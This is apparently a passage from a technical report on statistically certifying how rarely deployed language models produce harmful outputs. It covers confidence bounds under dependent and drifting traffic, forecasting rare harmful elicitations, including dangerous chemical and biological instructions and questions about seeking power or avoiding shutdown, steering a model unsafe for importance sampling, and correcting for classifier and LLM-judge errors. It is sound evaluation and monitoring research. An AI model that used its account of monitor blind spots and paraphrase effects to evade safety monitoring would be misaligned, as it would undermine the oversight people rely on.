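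If the assessor allows that tests might be correlated but gives no probability to a system with no faults, a long clean log can reduce confidence in the bound. A system with a low but positive failure rate will almost certainly fail at some point in a long enough series of independent tests. A system with a high failure rate can produce a clean series of any length if its tests are so strongly correlated that each success almost guarantees the next. As the clean log grows, the second explanation becomes more probable relative to the first. If the assessor gives some probability to a fault-free system, that explanation fits the clean log perfectly, and further clean tests cannot eventually eliminate confidence in the bound.

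## Dependence, drift and future traffic

The confidence bounds for independent interactions assume that every interaction has the same probability p of being flagged, whatever happened before it. When interactions influence one another, "the long-run rate" can mean two things, and a deployment log provides an estimate of only one.

### Two coins

Henzinger and colleagues explain the difference with two biased coins. Coin A has a 90% chance of landing heads and coin B has a 10% chance. If someone picks one of the coins at random before every toss, the tosses are independent and half of them are heads in the long run. If someone instead picks a coin at random once and tosses it forever, each toss still has a 50% chance of heads before the pick, but the long-run rate is 90% if the coin is A and 10% if it is B.

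The *rate of this run* is the limit of the running rate on the stream that occurs. The *average over runs* is the expected rate before anyone knows which coin will be picked. A log gives an estimate of the rate of its own run. After 10,000 tosses of coin A, the Hoeffding interval is about 90% ± 1.4 percentage points, which is sound for this run but far from the 50% average over runs. The whole log counts as a single observation for estimating that average, because it shows only which coin was picked. A thousand runs of one toss each would give a much better estimate of the average than one run of a million tosses.

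For a deployed model, the single pick could be the customer base that forms at launch. Suppose one deployment in ten attracts users whose traffic produces flags at a rate of 1%, and the others settle at 0.01%. The average over deployments is about 0.11%, although no deployment has that rate. An operator needs the rate for their own deployment. A regulator who approves the product before launch needs the average, and probably the 1% rate as well, and can get neither from a long log of one low-rate deployment.

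The lecture notes *Decomposition of Stationary Processes into Ergodic Components* show that any stationary process (one whose statistical behaviour does not change over time) is a mixture of ergodic components. Each component has its own long-run averages, and a run stays in one component forever.

The two cases can look alike in a short log. Suppose someone starts with a random coin and swaps it for the other after each toss with probability 1 in 1,000. Every run now has a long-run rate of 50%. But about nine in ten logs of 100 tosses contain tosses of only one coin, so their running rates are near 90% or 10%. For long logs, estimating the rate to a given precision takes about 640 times as many tosses as it would with independent tosses.

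### A bound based on the mixing time

The mixing time of such a process is usually defined as the number of steps after which every event's probability is within 1/4 of its long-run value, whatever the starting state. For the coins with a swap probability of 1 in 1,000, it is about 350 tosses.

In their 2025 work on fairness, Henzinger and colleagues construct a monitor for a partially observed Markov chain. The chain moves between hidden states, and the monitor sees only a label for each state, such as a flag of 0 or 1. The monitor does not need the transition probabilities, but it does need three assumptions:

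- The chain follows fixed transition probabilities, can get from any state to any other in a finite average time, and has no fixed period.
- It starts in its stationary distribution, so that each state has its long-run probability from the first step.
- The analyst knows an upper bound τ on the mixing time.

In *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik (2023) present an earlier version of the method and explain why it assumes a stationary start. The visible labels need not form a Markov chain even though the hidden states do. A stationary start gives every label the same expected value, so the running rate is an unbiased estimate. They argue that a system that has been running for a long time meets this assumption. A newly launched model does not, and an operator who wanted to discard the unrepresentative beginning of the log would need to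 know the mixing time to decide how much to discard.

For flags, the pointwise sound interval is

r_t ± √(9τ ln(2/δ) / (2t)),

and the uniformly sound interval is

r_t ± √(9τ ln(π²t²/(3δ)) / (2t)).

The pointwise formula is Hoeffding's with an extra factor of 9τ, so achieving the same width takes 9τ times as many interactions. With independent flags, changing one interaction moves the running rate by at most 1/t, but in a Markov chain, changing one state can also alter later states until the effect fades. The uniform formula divides δ among all times in the stream.

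The monitor can also average a function of n consecutive events with values between a and b. The factor 9τ/(2t) in both formulas then becomes

9τ · t · n² · (b − a)² / (2(t − n + 1)²).

A flag that depends on five consecutive replies therefore needs about 25 times as many interactions as one that depends on a single reply.

The half-widths after 10 million interactions, at 95% confidence, are as follows.

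| Bound on the mixing time | Pointwise, in percentage points | Uniform, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 1.28 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 12.8 |
| 170,590 | 53 | over 100 |

With a mixing time of only 10, the error is ±0.004 pointwise and ±0.013 uniformly. Both intervals are too wide for a threshold of 0.001, because even a log with no flags would leave upper bounds of 0.004 and 0.013. Reducing the half-width to 0.001 takes about 166 million interactions pointwise and 2.1 billion uniformly. Like Hoeffding's inequality, both formulas allow for a rate of 50%, which makes them very loose for rare flags.

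The mixing time in the last row comes from an experiment in which Henzinger and colleagues simulated a bank's lending decisions with a chain of 171 hidden states. They used a general theorem to calculate a safe bound of 170,590 on the chain's mixing time. They report that after about 700 million steps the estimate had nearly converged, but the confidence interval still covered every possible value from −1 to 1. They calculated that it would take about 4 billion observations to estimate, with an error of 0.1, the difference between two groups' approvals when each is measured as a share of all decisions. It would take about a trillion to estimate the difference between the approval rates within each group, which involves division.

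They also simulated a random walk on the eight corners of a cube. A general-purpose bound on its mixing time was 204.94 steps, and a bound specific to this walk was 7.45. The sharper bound makes the interval about five times narrower on the same data. These experiments used only pointwise sound monitors, so uniform guarantees would have required more observations.

### Could anyone know a model's mixing time?

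An analyst can calculate a bound for a cube or a simulated bank because the chain's transition matrix is known. But nobody has one for a language model's traffic, where the hidden state includes what users want, what they have learned from earlier replies, and what is in the news.

If traffic differs between weekdays and weekends, the state includes the day of the week. The day repeats with a fixed period, so the state always depends on the starting day, which violates the mixing assumption. Treating the cycle as slightly irregular would formally restore the assumption, but the mixing time would then be at least comparable to a week of traffic. If τ equals one week of traffic, the pointwise half-width after a year is about 57 percentage points.

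That figure is far too pessimistic if the weekly cycle barely affects the flags. If the rate varied only between 0.09% and 0.11% over the week, a few weeks of data might be enough to estimate the long-run rate well. The formula doesn't account for this, because it depends on the slowest-changing part of the hidden state, however little that part matters for harm. To get a narrower interval, an analyst has to assume something about how the hidden state affects the flags as well as how fast it changes.

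A monitor can estimate the transition probabilities of a fully observable Markov chain without knowing its mixing time, because each time the chain returns to a state, its next move is an independent draw. For example, in the run 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 3, the three visits to state 1 are followed by states 2, 1 and 2. Recording a move to state 2 as 1 and any other move as 0 gives the observations 1, 0, 1 for the transition from 1 to 2. An operator could use this method to bound the flag rate within each prompt category if the category were the whole state, but a category leaves out most of what influences a reply. The rate over all traffic also depends on how common each category will be.

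A monitor could also estimate the dependence from the log itself. Khaleghi and Lugosi's *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process* (2021) does this with mixing coefficients. The coefficient α(m) is the largest possible difference between the probability that two events both happen and the product of their separate probabilities, where one event concerns the past and the other lies at least m steps later. Their estimates converge to the true coefficients for a stationary ergodic process observed along a single path. *Strongly Consistent Estimation of the Extended ℓ1-Sum of φ-Mixing Coefficients* (2026) addresses the same problem for a stricter family of coefficients.

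Such an estimator is in effect a limit monitor for dependence, and it has the usual weakness of limit monitors. Khaleghi and Lugosi show that, for a finite log, the probability of an error larger than ε is at most a constant times ‖α‖/(tε²). But ‖α‖ is the sum of the true mixing coefficients, which the analyst is trying to estimate. A log of any length cannot rule out that ‖α‖ is too large for the estimate to be trustworthy.

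### Testing the assumptions on the log

Without assumptions beyond stationarity, an operator cannot usefully test a log for ergodicity before calculating the interval. A test's size is its highest probability of rejecting a true hypothesis, and its power is its probability of rejecting a false one. Loh (2024), in *Approximation with Ergodic Processes and Testability*, proves that no test of ergodicity among stationary processes in general has power greater than its size, however long the log. A test with a size of 5% therefore does no better than a rule that ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time.

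The two coins show why. If someone picks a coin once and keeps it, the process is not ergodic. If someone also swaps the coins with probability one in a trillion after each toss, the process is ergodic and its long-run rate is 50%. In a log of a million tosses, the chance of any swap is less than one in a million, so any test must reject the two processes with almost the same probability. A longer log does not help, because the swap probability could be smaller still. Loh proves that every stationary process has near-copies of both kinds, ergodic and non-ergodic. The result also covers the narrower property that the running average converges to the expected value, which fails for the coin picked once. Tests of ergodicity exist for series with a Markov structure, but the analyst has to assume that structure.

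Assuming ergodicity is not enough either. *Independence clustering (without a matrix)* (2017) notes that the frequencies in an ergodic process can converge arbitrarily slowly. Suppose a model alternates at random between clean spells and spells in which every output is harmful, each lasting trillions of interactions on average, and the harmful spells take up 0.2% of the time. The long-run rate is 0.2%, twice a ceiling of 0.1%. A log of a million interactions that starts at a random time has about a 99.8% chance of containing no flags. A monitor that would certify a model that never produces harmful outputs after a million interactions would therefore almost always certify this one too.

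*Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* (2019) gives a general criterion for when a test can keep its false-rejection rate below a fixed level at every log length and still eventually reject the hypothesis whenever it is false. The criterion is that if a process is a limit of processes satisfying the hypothesis, its ergodic components must also satisfy it with probability 1. The hypothesis "the long-run rate is at least 0.1%" fails this criterion. As the spells in the example grow longer, the process approaches one that is randomly fixed at the start as always clean or always harmful. The clean component has a rate of zero, which violates the hypothesis. So even among ergodic processes, no test can limit false certification to 5% and also be sure to eventually certify every model below the ceiling.

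Some questions about dependence can be answered in the limit. Yao (2026) notes in *Independence Is Not Always Consistently Testable* that known tests eventually determine correctly whether the values of a single stationary ergodic process are independent and identically distributed. Yao's own theorem concerns two processes observed side by side, such as the flags from two products. If a test detects every kind of dependence between them with probability tending to 1, then for some independent pair its false-alarm probability keeps returning to nearly one half or more as the sample grows.

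The proof uses streams that alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 except for one repeated 0 in each very long cycle. Two such streams can be independent and have different cycle lengths, but in a short log both usually alternate perfectly, and about half the time they are identical. A test that reliably detects copying will then raise a false alarm. Yao layers such streams so that the test fails again at larger and larger sample sizes. The deeper layers appear too rarely to affect shorter logs.

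Stationarity is just as hard to confirm, since a process can be stationary for a trillion interactions and then change. *Stationarity as a Path Property with Applications in Time Series Analysis* (2015) identifies a set of paths on which a well-behaved stationarity test, applied to a moving window, rejects no more often in the long run than its size allows. Such a path is "statistically indistinguishable" from a typical path of a stationary process, whatever process produced it. Tests can still detect particular departures, such as a jump in the rate, but passing them is weak evidence that the next month will resemble the last.

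### Conversations, users and updates

These impossibility results rely on contrived processes. Xie gives more ordinary reasons to doubt the usual assumptions for language models. Many statistical guarantees require exchangeability, which means that every reordering of the interactions is equally probable. Exchangeability does not require independence. For example, if a coin is picked at random from coins with different biases and then tossed repeatedly, the tosses are exchangeable but not independent.

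Within a conversation, the next prompt depends on the last reply, and earlier events also affect later outputs through retrieved documents and tool outputs. Users adapt between conversations. Someone who gets a refusal may rephrase the request, and someone who finds a phrasing that works may reuse or share it, so one harmful output makes others more likely. Updates change the process itself. Xie lists changes to the model, retrieval system, tools and refusal policy, any of which can alter how the system responds to the same context.

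These problems need different remedies. Counting by conversation removes the dependence between replies in the same conversation, if conversations are otherwise unrelated. It does not remove the dependence created when a phrasing spreads among thousands of users. After an update, the old log is not a sample from the new system, whatever the unit of counting. Xie suggests suspending old calibration guarantees and rebuilding them when monitoring detects a new regime.

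Xie offers an argument without data, but the OpenAI flag rates that Williams and colleagues reported changed between successive models and from week to week. Any change in the service's rate, whatever its cause, violates the monitor's assumption of a constant p.

Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a fixed model is to give a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, with no attempt to get around safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated probability of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer. For the most effective of that question's 25 paraphrases, the probability was 19%. A shift in how users phrase their requests could therefore raise the flag rate without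 any change in the model or in what people want from it.

### What survives arbitrary dependence

One kind of bound holds without assuming stationarity or a mixing time. Let p_t be the probability that interaction t receives a flag, given everything before it. This probability may rise after a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) starts to circulate and fall after an update. However the interactions depend on one another, x_t − p_t has an expected value of zero given the past. The running total of these differences is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next change is always zero.

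The confidence sequence of Howard and colleagues covers any martingale with bounded steps, which is the form in which Henzinger and colleagues state it. With probability at least 95%, the running rate stays within the stated distance of the average

(p_1 + p_2 + … + p_t) / t

at every moment at once. After 10 million interactions that distance is about 0.07 percentage points, compared with 1.28 for the uniform bound with a mixing time of 10. The martingale bound is narrower mainly because it has a less ambitious target. It covers the average risk that the model posed in the interactions so far, not the long-run rate.

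The bound from a clean log also holds when the flag probability varies between interactions. If the probabilities p_1, …, p_n are fixed in advance, the chance of no flags in n interactions is (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n), which is at most (1 − p̄)^n, where p̄ is the average of the p_t. The betting argument extends the result to probabilities that depend on the past. So 2,995 interactions without a flag still give 95% confidence that the average flag probability over those interactions was below 1 in 1,000.

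However, the certificate now expires, because a changing p_t can move the average back into a range the monitor has excluded, whereas a rate excluded under a constant p stays excluded. Suppose the flag probability is 0.01% for the first 10 million interactions and 1% afterwards. The average reaches a ceiling of 0.1% only after another million interactions, which contain about 10,000 flags. Until then, the bound can be correct and the average is below the ceiling, even though the current rate is ten times the ceiling. Detecting the change itself requires an alarm for drift.

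The difference between the running rate and the average of the p_t converges to 0 with probability 1, so they have the same upper limit. If p_t never exceeded 0.1% in any future interaction, the long-run rate could not exceed 0.1% either. But whether that condition holds depends on future users and future versions of the model, and the martingale bound cannot establish it.

### Forecasting rare harms from a sample of queries

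Before launch, a developer has to predict the harm in future traffic from a sample of queries. A test of 1,000 queries can produce no harmful replies even when a deployment with millions of queries will produce some. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this difference in scale in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each query they estimate an *elicitation probability*, the probability that a randomly sampled reply shows the harmful behaviour. A query that the model refuses at first may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million.

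The forecast extrapolates from the largest of these elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the probability that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues transform each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and use extreme value theory to argue that the score of Q(n) should grow linearly with ln n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the extreme-value distribution it uses.

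For example, suppose Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000. Then −ln Q(n) falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5, and the method assumes it falls by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in n.

| Number of queries n | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |

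In the main experiments, a model generated queries asking for instructions for 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each substance. Jones and colleagues forecast results for up to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000, or for up to 500,000 by resampling. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries. The table gives the average error in powers of ten.

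| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set level | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one target output (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, but the errors varied widely. The Gumbel-tail forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and Jones and colleagues report 86% by the same measure for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The Gumbel-tail highest-probability forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

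Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which is easy to compute but misses every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether a relevant keyword appeared anywhere. The average error for the highest probability was only 0.17 powers of ten. They also tested multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, varying the system prompt instead of the query. The average absolute error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method.

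### Estimating rare outputs with an unsafe copy

Sampling hundreds of replies to every query is expensive, and still too few when the harmful reply is a one-in-10,000 event. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating the probability of rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes harmful replies more likely. They sample replies from this version and weight each harmful one by how much less likely it is under the original model. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of reply x under the original and the unsafe model, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate is the average of

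h(x) · p(x)/q(x)

over the sampled replies. Suppose the unsafe model replies harmfully half the time, and each harmful reply is 5,000 times as likely under it as under the original. The estimate is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful reply at all.

If the unsafe model differs too much from the original, a few replies with huge weights will dominate the average. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' word probabilities, or switch to the original after the first few tokens, and choose the settings that should give the most stable estimates. Their results matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per query with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

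Even in ordinary samples, checking only one reply can miss a lot. For 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks, Angell and colleagues compared each model's most predictable reply with 10,000 random ones.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with a harmful reply among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
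| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These figures are shares of requests, not replies. A request in the last column may produce one harmful reply in 10,000, so it would add little to a flag rate unless users sent it often.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the risk on unseen queries. If a share s of queries has a harm probability above some level, the chance that n independent queries include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − s)^n. For s = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this is 63%. They estimated s from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and found that the formula closely predicted the results for the other 70%.

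This was an easy test of generalisation. Each original request had 25 paraphrases, so a random split almost certainly put some paraphrases of every request in both parts. The method also needs access to the model's weights and depends on an automated judge. The experiments cover only single-turn replies from models that do not write out their reasoning first. Extending the method to conversations would require a simulated user, whose realism would limit the accuracy of the estimate.

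### When future queries differ

Both forecasting methods assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. Jones and colleagues state this assumption formally but did not study what happens when it fails. They hope historical queries will be representative for many kinds of risk, but note that adversaries may adapt to the model and users may find new applications for it. A beta test can bring the sample closer to real use, but it doesn't help with changes over time.

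A small change in the queries can push the rate of harmful outputs above a low limit. Suppose the flag rate on the sampled distribution is exactly 0.05%, and a new kind of query appears that gets a harmful reply half the time. The overall rate doubles to 0.1% once the new queries make up about 0.1% of traffic. A larger sample of the old queries would only estimate the 0.05% more precisely.

Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecasts on live traffic, which would keep the sample recent and could indicate how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. The queries would then need to stay similar only until the next forecast. This assumption is much easier to defend than one about all future traffic, but it supports a bound only for the coming days or weeks, not for the long-run rate.

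## From flagged outputs to harmful outputs

The bounds and forecasts so far apply to the rate of flagged outputs, but a developer or regulator wants to know the rate of harmful ones. The two rates differ when a classifier misses harmful outputs or flags harmless ones. If harm is rare, even a very accurate classifier can produce a flag rate many times the harm rate.

### How classifier errors distort the rate

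A classifier's *sensitivity* s is the share of harmful outputs that it flags. Its *specificity* c is the share of harmless outputs that it leaves unflagged. If h is the true rate of harmful outputs, the flag rate f is

f = s·h + (1 − c)(1 − h).

The first term counts the harmful outputs that the classifier catches, and the second counts false flags. Solving for h gives

h = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

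Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' outputs. The correction works only if s + c is greater than 1, meaning the classifier flags a larger share of harmful outputs than of harmless ones. It also requires the classifier's actual values of s and c on the stream in question, but the interactions need not be independent.

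Suppose 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful, the sensitivity is 0.9 and the specificity is 0.999. Ten million outputs then divide as follows.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,999 | 10,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,989,001 | 9,989,101 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 1 in 920 outputs, and only 8% of those are harmful. With the right values of s and c, the correction recovers the true rate of 100 harmful outputs per million, but small errors in those values change the estimate greatly.

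| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected harm rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.999 (correct) | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.9995 | 656 |
| 0.9 | 0.99895 | 44 |
| 0.9 | 0.9985 | −456 |
| 0.8 | 0.999 | 113 |

False flags are ten times as common as harmful outputs here, so a small error in the assumed specificity can shift the estimate by more than the true rate of harmful outputs. A negative estimate is clearly wrong, but the estimate of 44 per million looks plausible even though it is less than half the true rate. An error in the assumed sensitivity has a much smaller effect.

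*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of the content that users view. If 0.1% of views violate a policy and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of the apparent violations are false. The team normally reports the uncorrected rate and corrects it once the false-flag rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example above, the false-flag rate is 92% of the measured rate.

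### Why more traffic does not help

As the log grows, the running rate converges to f, not h. If an operator assumes a specificity of 0.9995, the corrected estimate therefore converges to 656 per million. This estimate is wrong, and a longer log makes it look more precise without correcting the error.

If the operator measures s and c instead of assuming them, the measurements have their own sampling error. Lee and colleagues use a *calibration set*, a collection of outputs that both humans and the judge have labelled. With m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful outputs in that set, and n outputs that only the judge has labelled, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

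[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − h)²c(1 − c)/m₀ + h²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)².

Only the first term shrinks as traffic grows. To estimate a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 to within half its value at 95% confidence, humans would have to label about 1.9 million harmless outputs, even with unlimited traffic. They could reach the same precision by reading about 154,000 randomly chosen outputs without using the classifier.

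Calibration sets are usually far smaller. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a GPT-5.4 judge decides whether pairs of comments from different reviewers are similar. The calibration set has 164 pairs, of which 94 are dissimilar, and the judge called 3 of those 94 similar. A 95% interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 0.7% to 9%. That may be precise enough to measure something common, but the interval is hundreds of times wider than a harm rate of 1 in 10,000.

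A reported interval should include this uncertainty. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian leanings in language models, does so by repeatedly resampling the human-labelled data as well as the test data and recalculating the corrected rate each time.

An operator who needs only a ceiling on the harm rate h does not need to know the classifier's specificity. False flags can only raise the flag rate, so h is at most f/s. In the example, the harm rate is therefore at most 1 in 826, which supports a ceiling of 1 in 500 but not 1 in 1,000. The operator still needs a reliable lower limit on the sensitivity, which depends on how many harmful outputs the classifier misses.

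### Reading flagged and unflagged outputs

Human reviewers can measure both kinds of error on the traffic itself. If a share a of flagged outputs and a share b of unflagged outputs are harmful, then

h = f·a + (1 − f)·b.

The rate of flagged harm takes little review to estimate. Among 1,000 randomly chosen flags in the example, reviewers would find about 83 real harms, which puts the rate between about 71 and 109 per million outputs. The true rate is 90 per million.

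The rate of harm among unflagged outputs is much harder to bound, because it is only 1 in 100,000. If reviewers read N random unflagged outputs and find no harm, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 3/N.

| Unflagged outputs read | Bound on missed harms if all are harmless | Chance that all are harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,000 per million | 97% |
| 30,000 | 100 per million | 74% |
| 300,000 | 10 per million | 5% |

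After 1,000 flags and an audit of 30,000 unflagged outputs that found no harm, the upper bound on the rate of all harmful outputs is about 209 per million. The classifier's sensitivity could still be as low as about 47%, because the audit doesn't rule out 100 missed harms per million alongside the 90 that the classifier catches.

If the reviewers had instead read 31,000 random outputs, they would have found about three harmful ones, giving an upper bound of about 250 per million. Sampling flagged and unflagged outputs separately improves the upper bound only a little, because the reviewers must still read enough unflagged outputs to rule out missed harms. It improves the lower bound more, from about 20 to 71 per million.

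These bounds depend on choosing the audited outputs at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) separates what audited labels establish by themselves from what the sampling method adds. Suppose reviewers read 30,000 of a million outputs and find no harm. Going by the labels alone, the harm rate in that million could be anywhere from 0% to 97%, since all the unread outputs might be harmful. The bound of 100 per million holds because the 30,000 were chosen at random, so user complaints or a collection of suspicious-looking outputs can't replace the sample.

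Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly call 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs harmful, reviewing 30,000 unflagged outputs will produce about 30 apparent misses, although the expected number of real ones is 0.3. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent miss. Even experts may not settle every case. OpenAI found that clinicians rating ChatGPT's responses on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

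### Choosing which outputs to read

A classifier usually scores an output before flagging it, and reviewers can use the score to choose what to read. In *stratified sampling*, they divide outputs into groups by score, sample more heavily from the riskier groups, and weight each group by its share of traffic. Dobi and colleagues give each item its own selection probability, which rises with its risk score and number of views. They weight each sampled item by the inverse of that probability, so an item with a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts 50 times.

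Over a year at Pinterest, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. In a simulation, it raised the share from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the confidence interval about 46% narrower.

The method can lose precision if it favours high scores too strongly. When the simulation used the fourth power of the score instead of the score itself, the interval became 2.9 times wider. Low-scoring items then had tiny selection probabilities, so the few that the sample included had very large weights.

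Every output must also have some chance of being selected, or the sample provides no information about the outputs it excludes. For a language model, such a sample is most likely to miss new kinds of harm that are scored as safe. Reviewers still have to read many low-scoring outputs to bound the rate of these harms.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to save human labels is to use the machine labels to adjust a human estimate. *Prediction-powered inference* starts from the flag rate over all traffic. It then takes a random sample that humans have also labelled and subtracts the average amount by which the classifier overcounts harm there. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human estimate and adjusts it:

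h = (harm rate in the human sample) + λ × (flag rate in all traffic − flag rate in the human sample).

If the human sample contains unusually many flags, it probably contains unusually many harmful outputs too, so the adjustment lowers the estimate. The factor λ sets how much each flag counts. In the worked example, the best value is about 0.08, because only 8% of flagged outputs are harmful.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variances of these estimators and proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. The variances below are for the worked example, assuming unlimited machine labels and the same number of human labels for each method.

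| Method | Variance relative to a random human audit |
|---|---|
| Random human audit without the classifier | 1 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 12.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.1 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.93 |
| Separate human samples of flagged and unflagged outputs, best split | 0.12 |

Two of the methods are much worse than ignoring the classifier, because false flags far outnumber the rare harms. PPI++ avoids this loss but reduces the variance by only 7%. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless outputs instead of 1 in 1,000, PPI++ would reduce the variance by about 81%, so the same precision would require about a fifth as many human labels.

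The last row is less useful for certification than it looks. Most such samples contain no missed harms, and the upper bound on missed harms still depends on how many unflagged outputs the reviewers have read.

According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work that applies these methods to AI evaluation assumes that earlier results do not influence which items get human labels. A monitor that triggers more audits after a burst of flags breaks this assumption and needs one of the newer extensions for adaptive sampling.

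### Reusing a calibration set

Random traffic contains so few harmful outputs that a developer may prefer to add harmful examples to the calibration set. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows this because it uses the classifier's error rates on harmful and harmless outputs separately. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains unbiased when the calibration set and the traffic have different harm rates, whereas prediction-powered inference does not. In the worked example, prediction-powered inference with a half-harmful calibration set would give an estimate of about 5%, some 500 times the true rate.

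But the sensitivity and specificity must be the same in the calibration set and in the traffic. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when they differ, using two LLM judges to grade two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's.

| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead, in percentage points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 |
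|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one calibration set for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++, a calibration set for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse, and its confidence intervals lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. Both judges were much less accurate on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's. For Gemma 3, s + c − 1 was 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other. The correction divides by this number, so it magnified the mismatch. PPI++ identified the better model but greatly overestimated its lead.

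The same problem arises whenever the deployed model changes. Suppose an update changes the model's style, and the classifier's false-flag rate rises from 0.10% to 0.12%. With the old calibration, the corrected harm rate in the worked example rises from 100 to 322 per million, although the model is no more harmful than before.

Dobi and colleagues guard against such errors by sending humans a random part of each day's sample, chosen with the same probabilities as the rest. When the measured rate jumps, they relabel the same items and have experts check the most influential positives before accepting the change as real. They also found that decision quality, rather than sample size, often limits how trustworthy the metric is, and that adding machine labels alone does not help in those cases.

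### Results with language-model judges

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Intervals based on its raw grades almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' replies, the corrected 95% intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

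Lee and colleagues also asked when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this standard, but GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The advantage is greatest when about half the outputs are positive, so rare harms are an unfavourable case for the method.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, address certification directly. They convert a ceiling θ on the harm rate into a ceiling on the flag rate,

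(1 − c) + (s + c − 1)θ,

then subtract a margin for the uncertainty in the flag rate and in the judge's measured errors. The model passes if its flag rate is below the result. In the worked example, a harm ceiling of 200 per million becomes a flag ceiling of about 1,180 per million, while the model's flag rate is 1,090. With unlimited traffic, the model would still have only an even chance of passing if humans had labelled about 330,000 harmless outputs. A purely human test of about 54,000 random outputs would give it the same chance.

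In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of model responses, Feng and colleagues found a large gap between their practical test and an ideal one that uses the judge's exact error rates. One of their simulations used 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a ceiling of 25%, which is 2,500 times the harm rate in the worked example.

### Published rates from real traffic

OpenAI has published two sets of rates for ChatGPT traffic, one in its October 2025 report on sensitive conversations and one in the 2026 study by Williams and colleagues.

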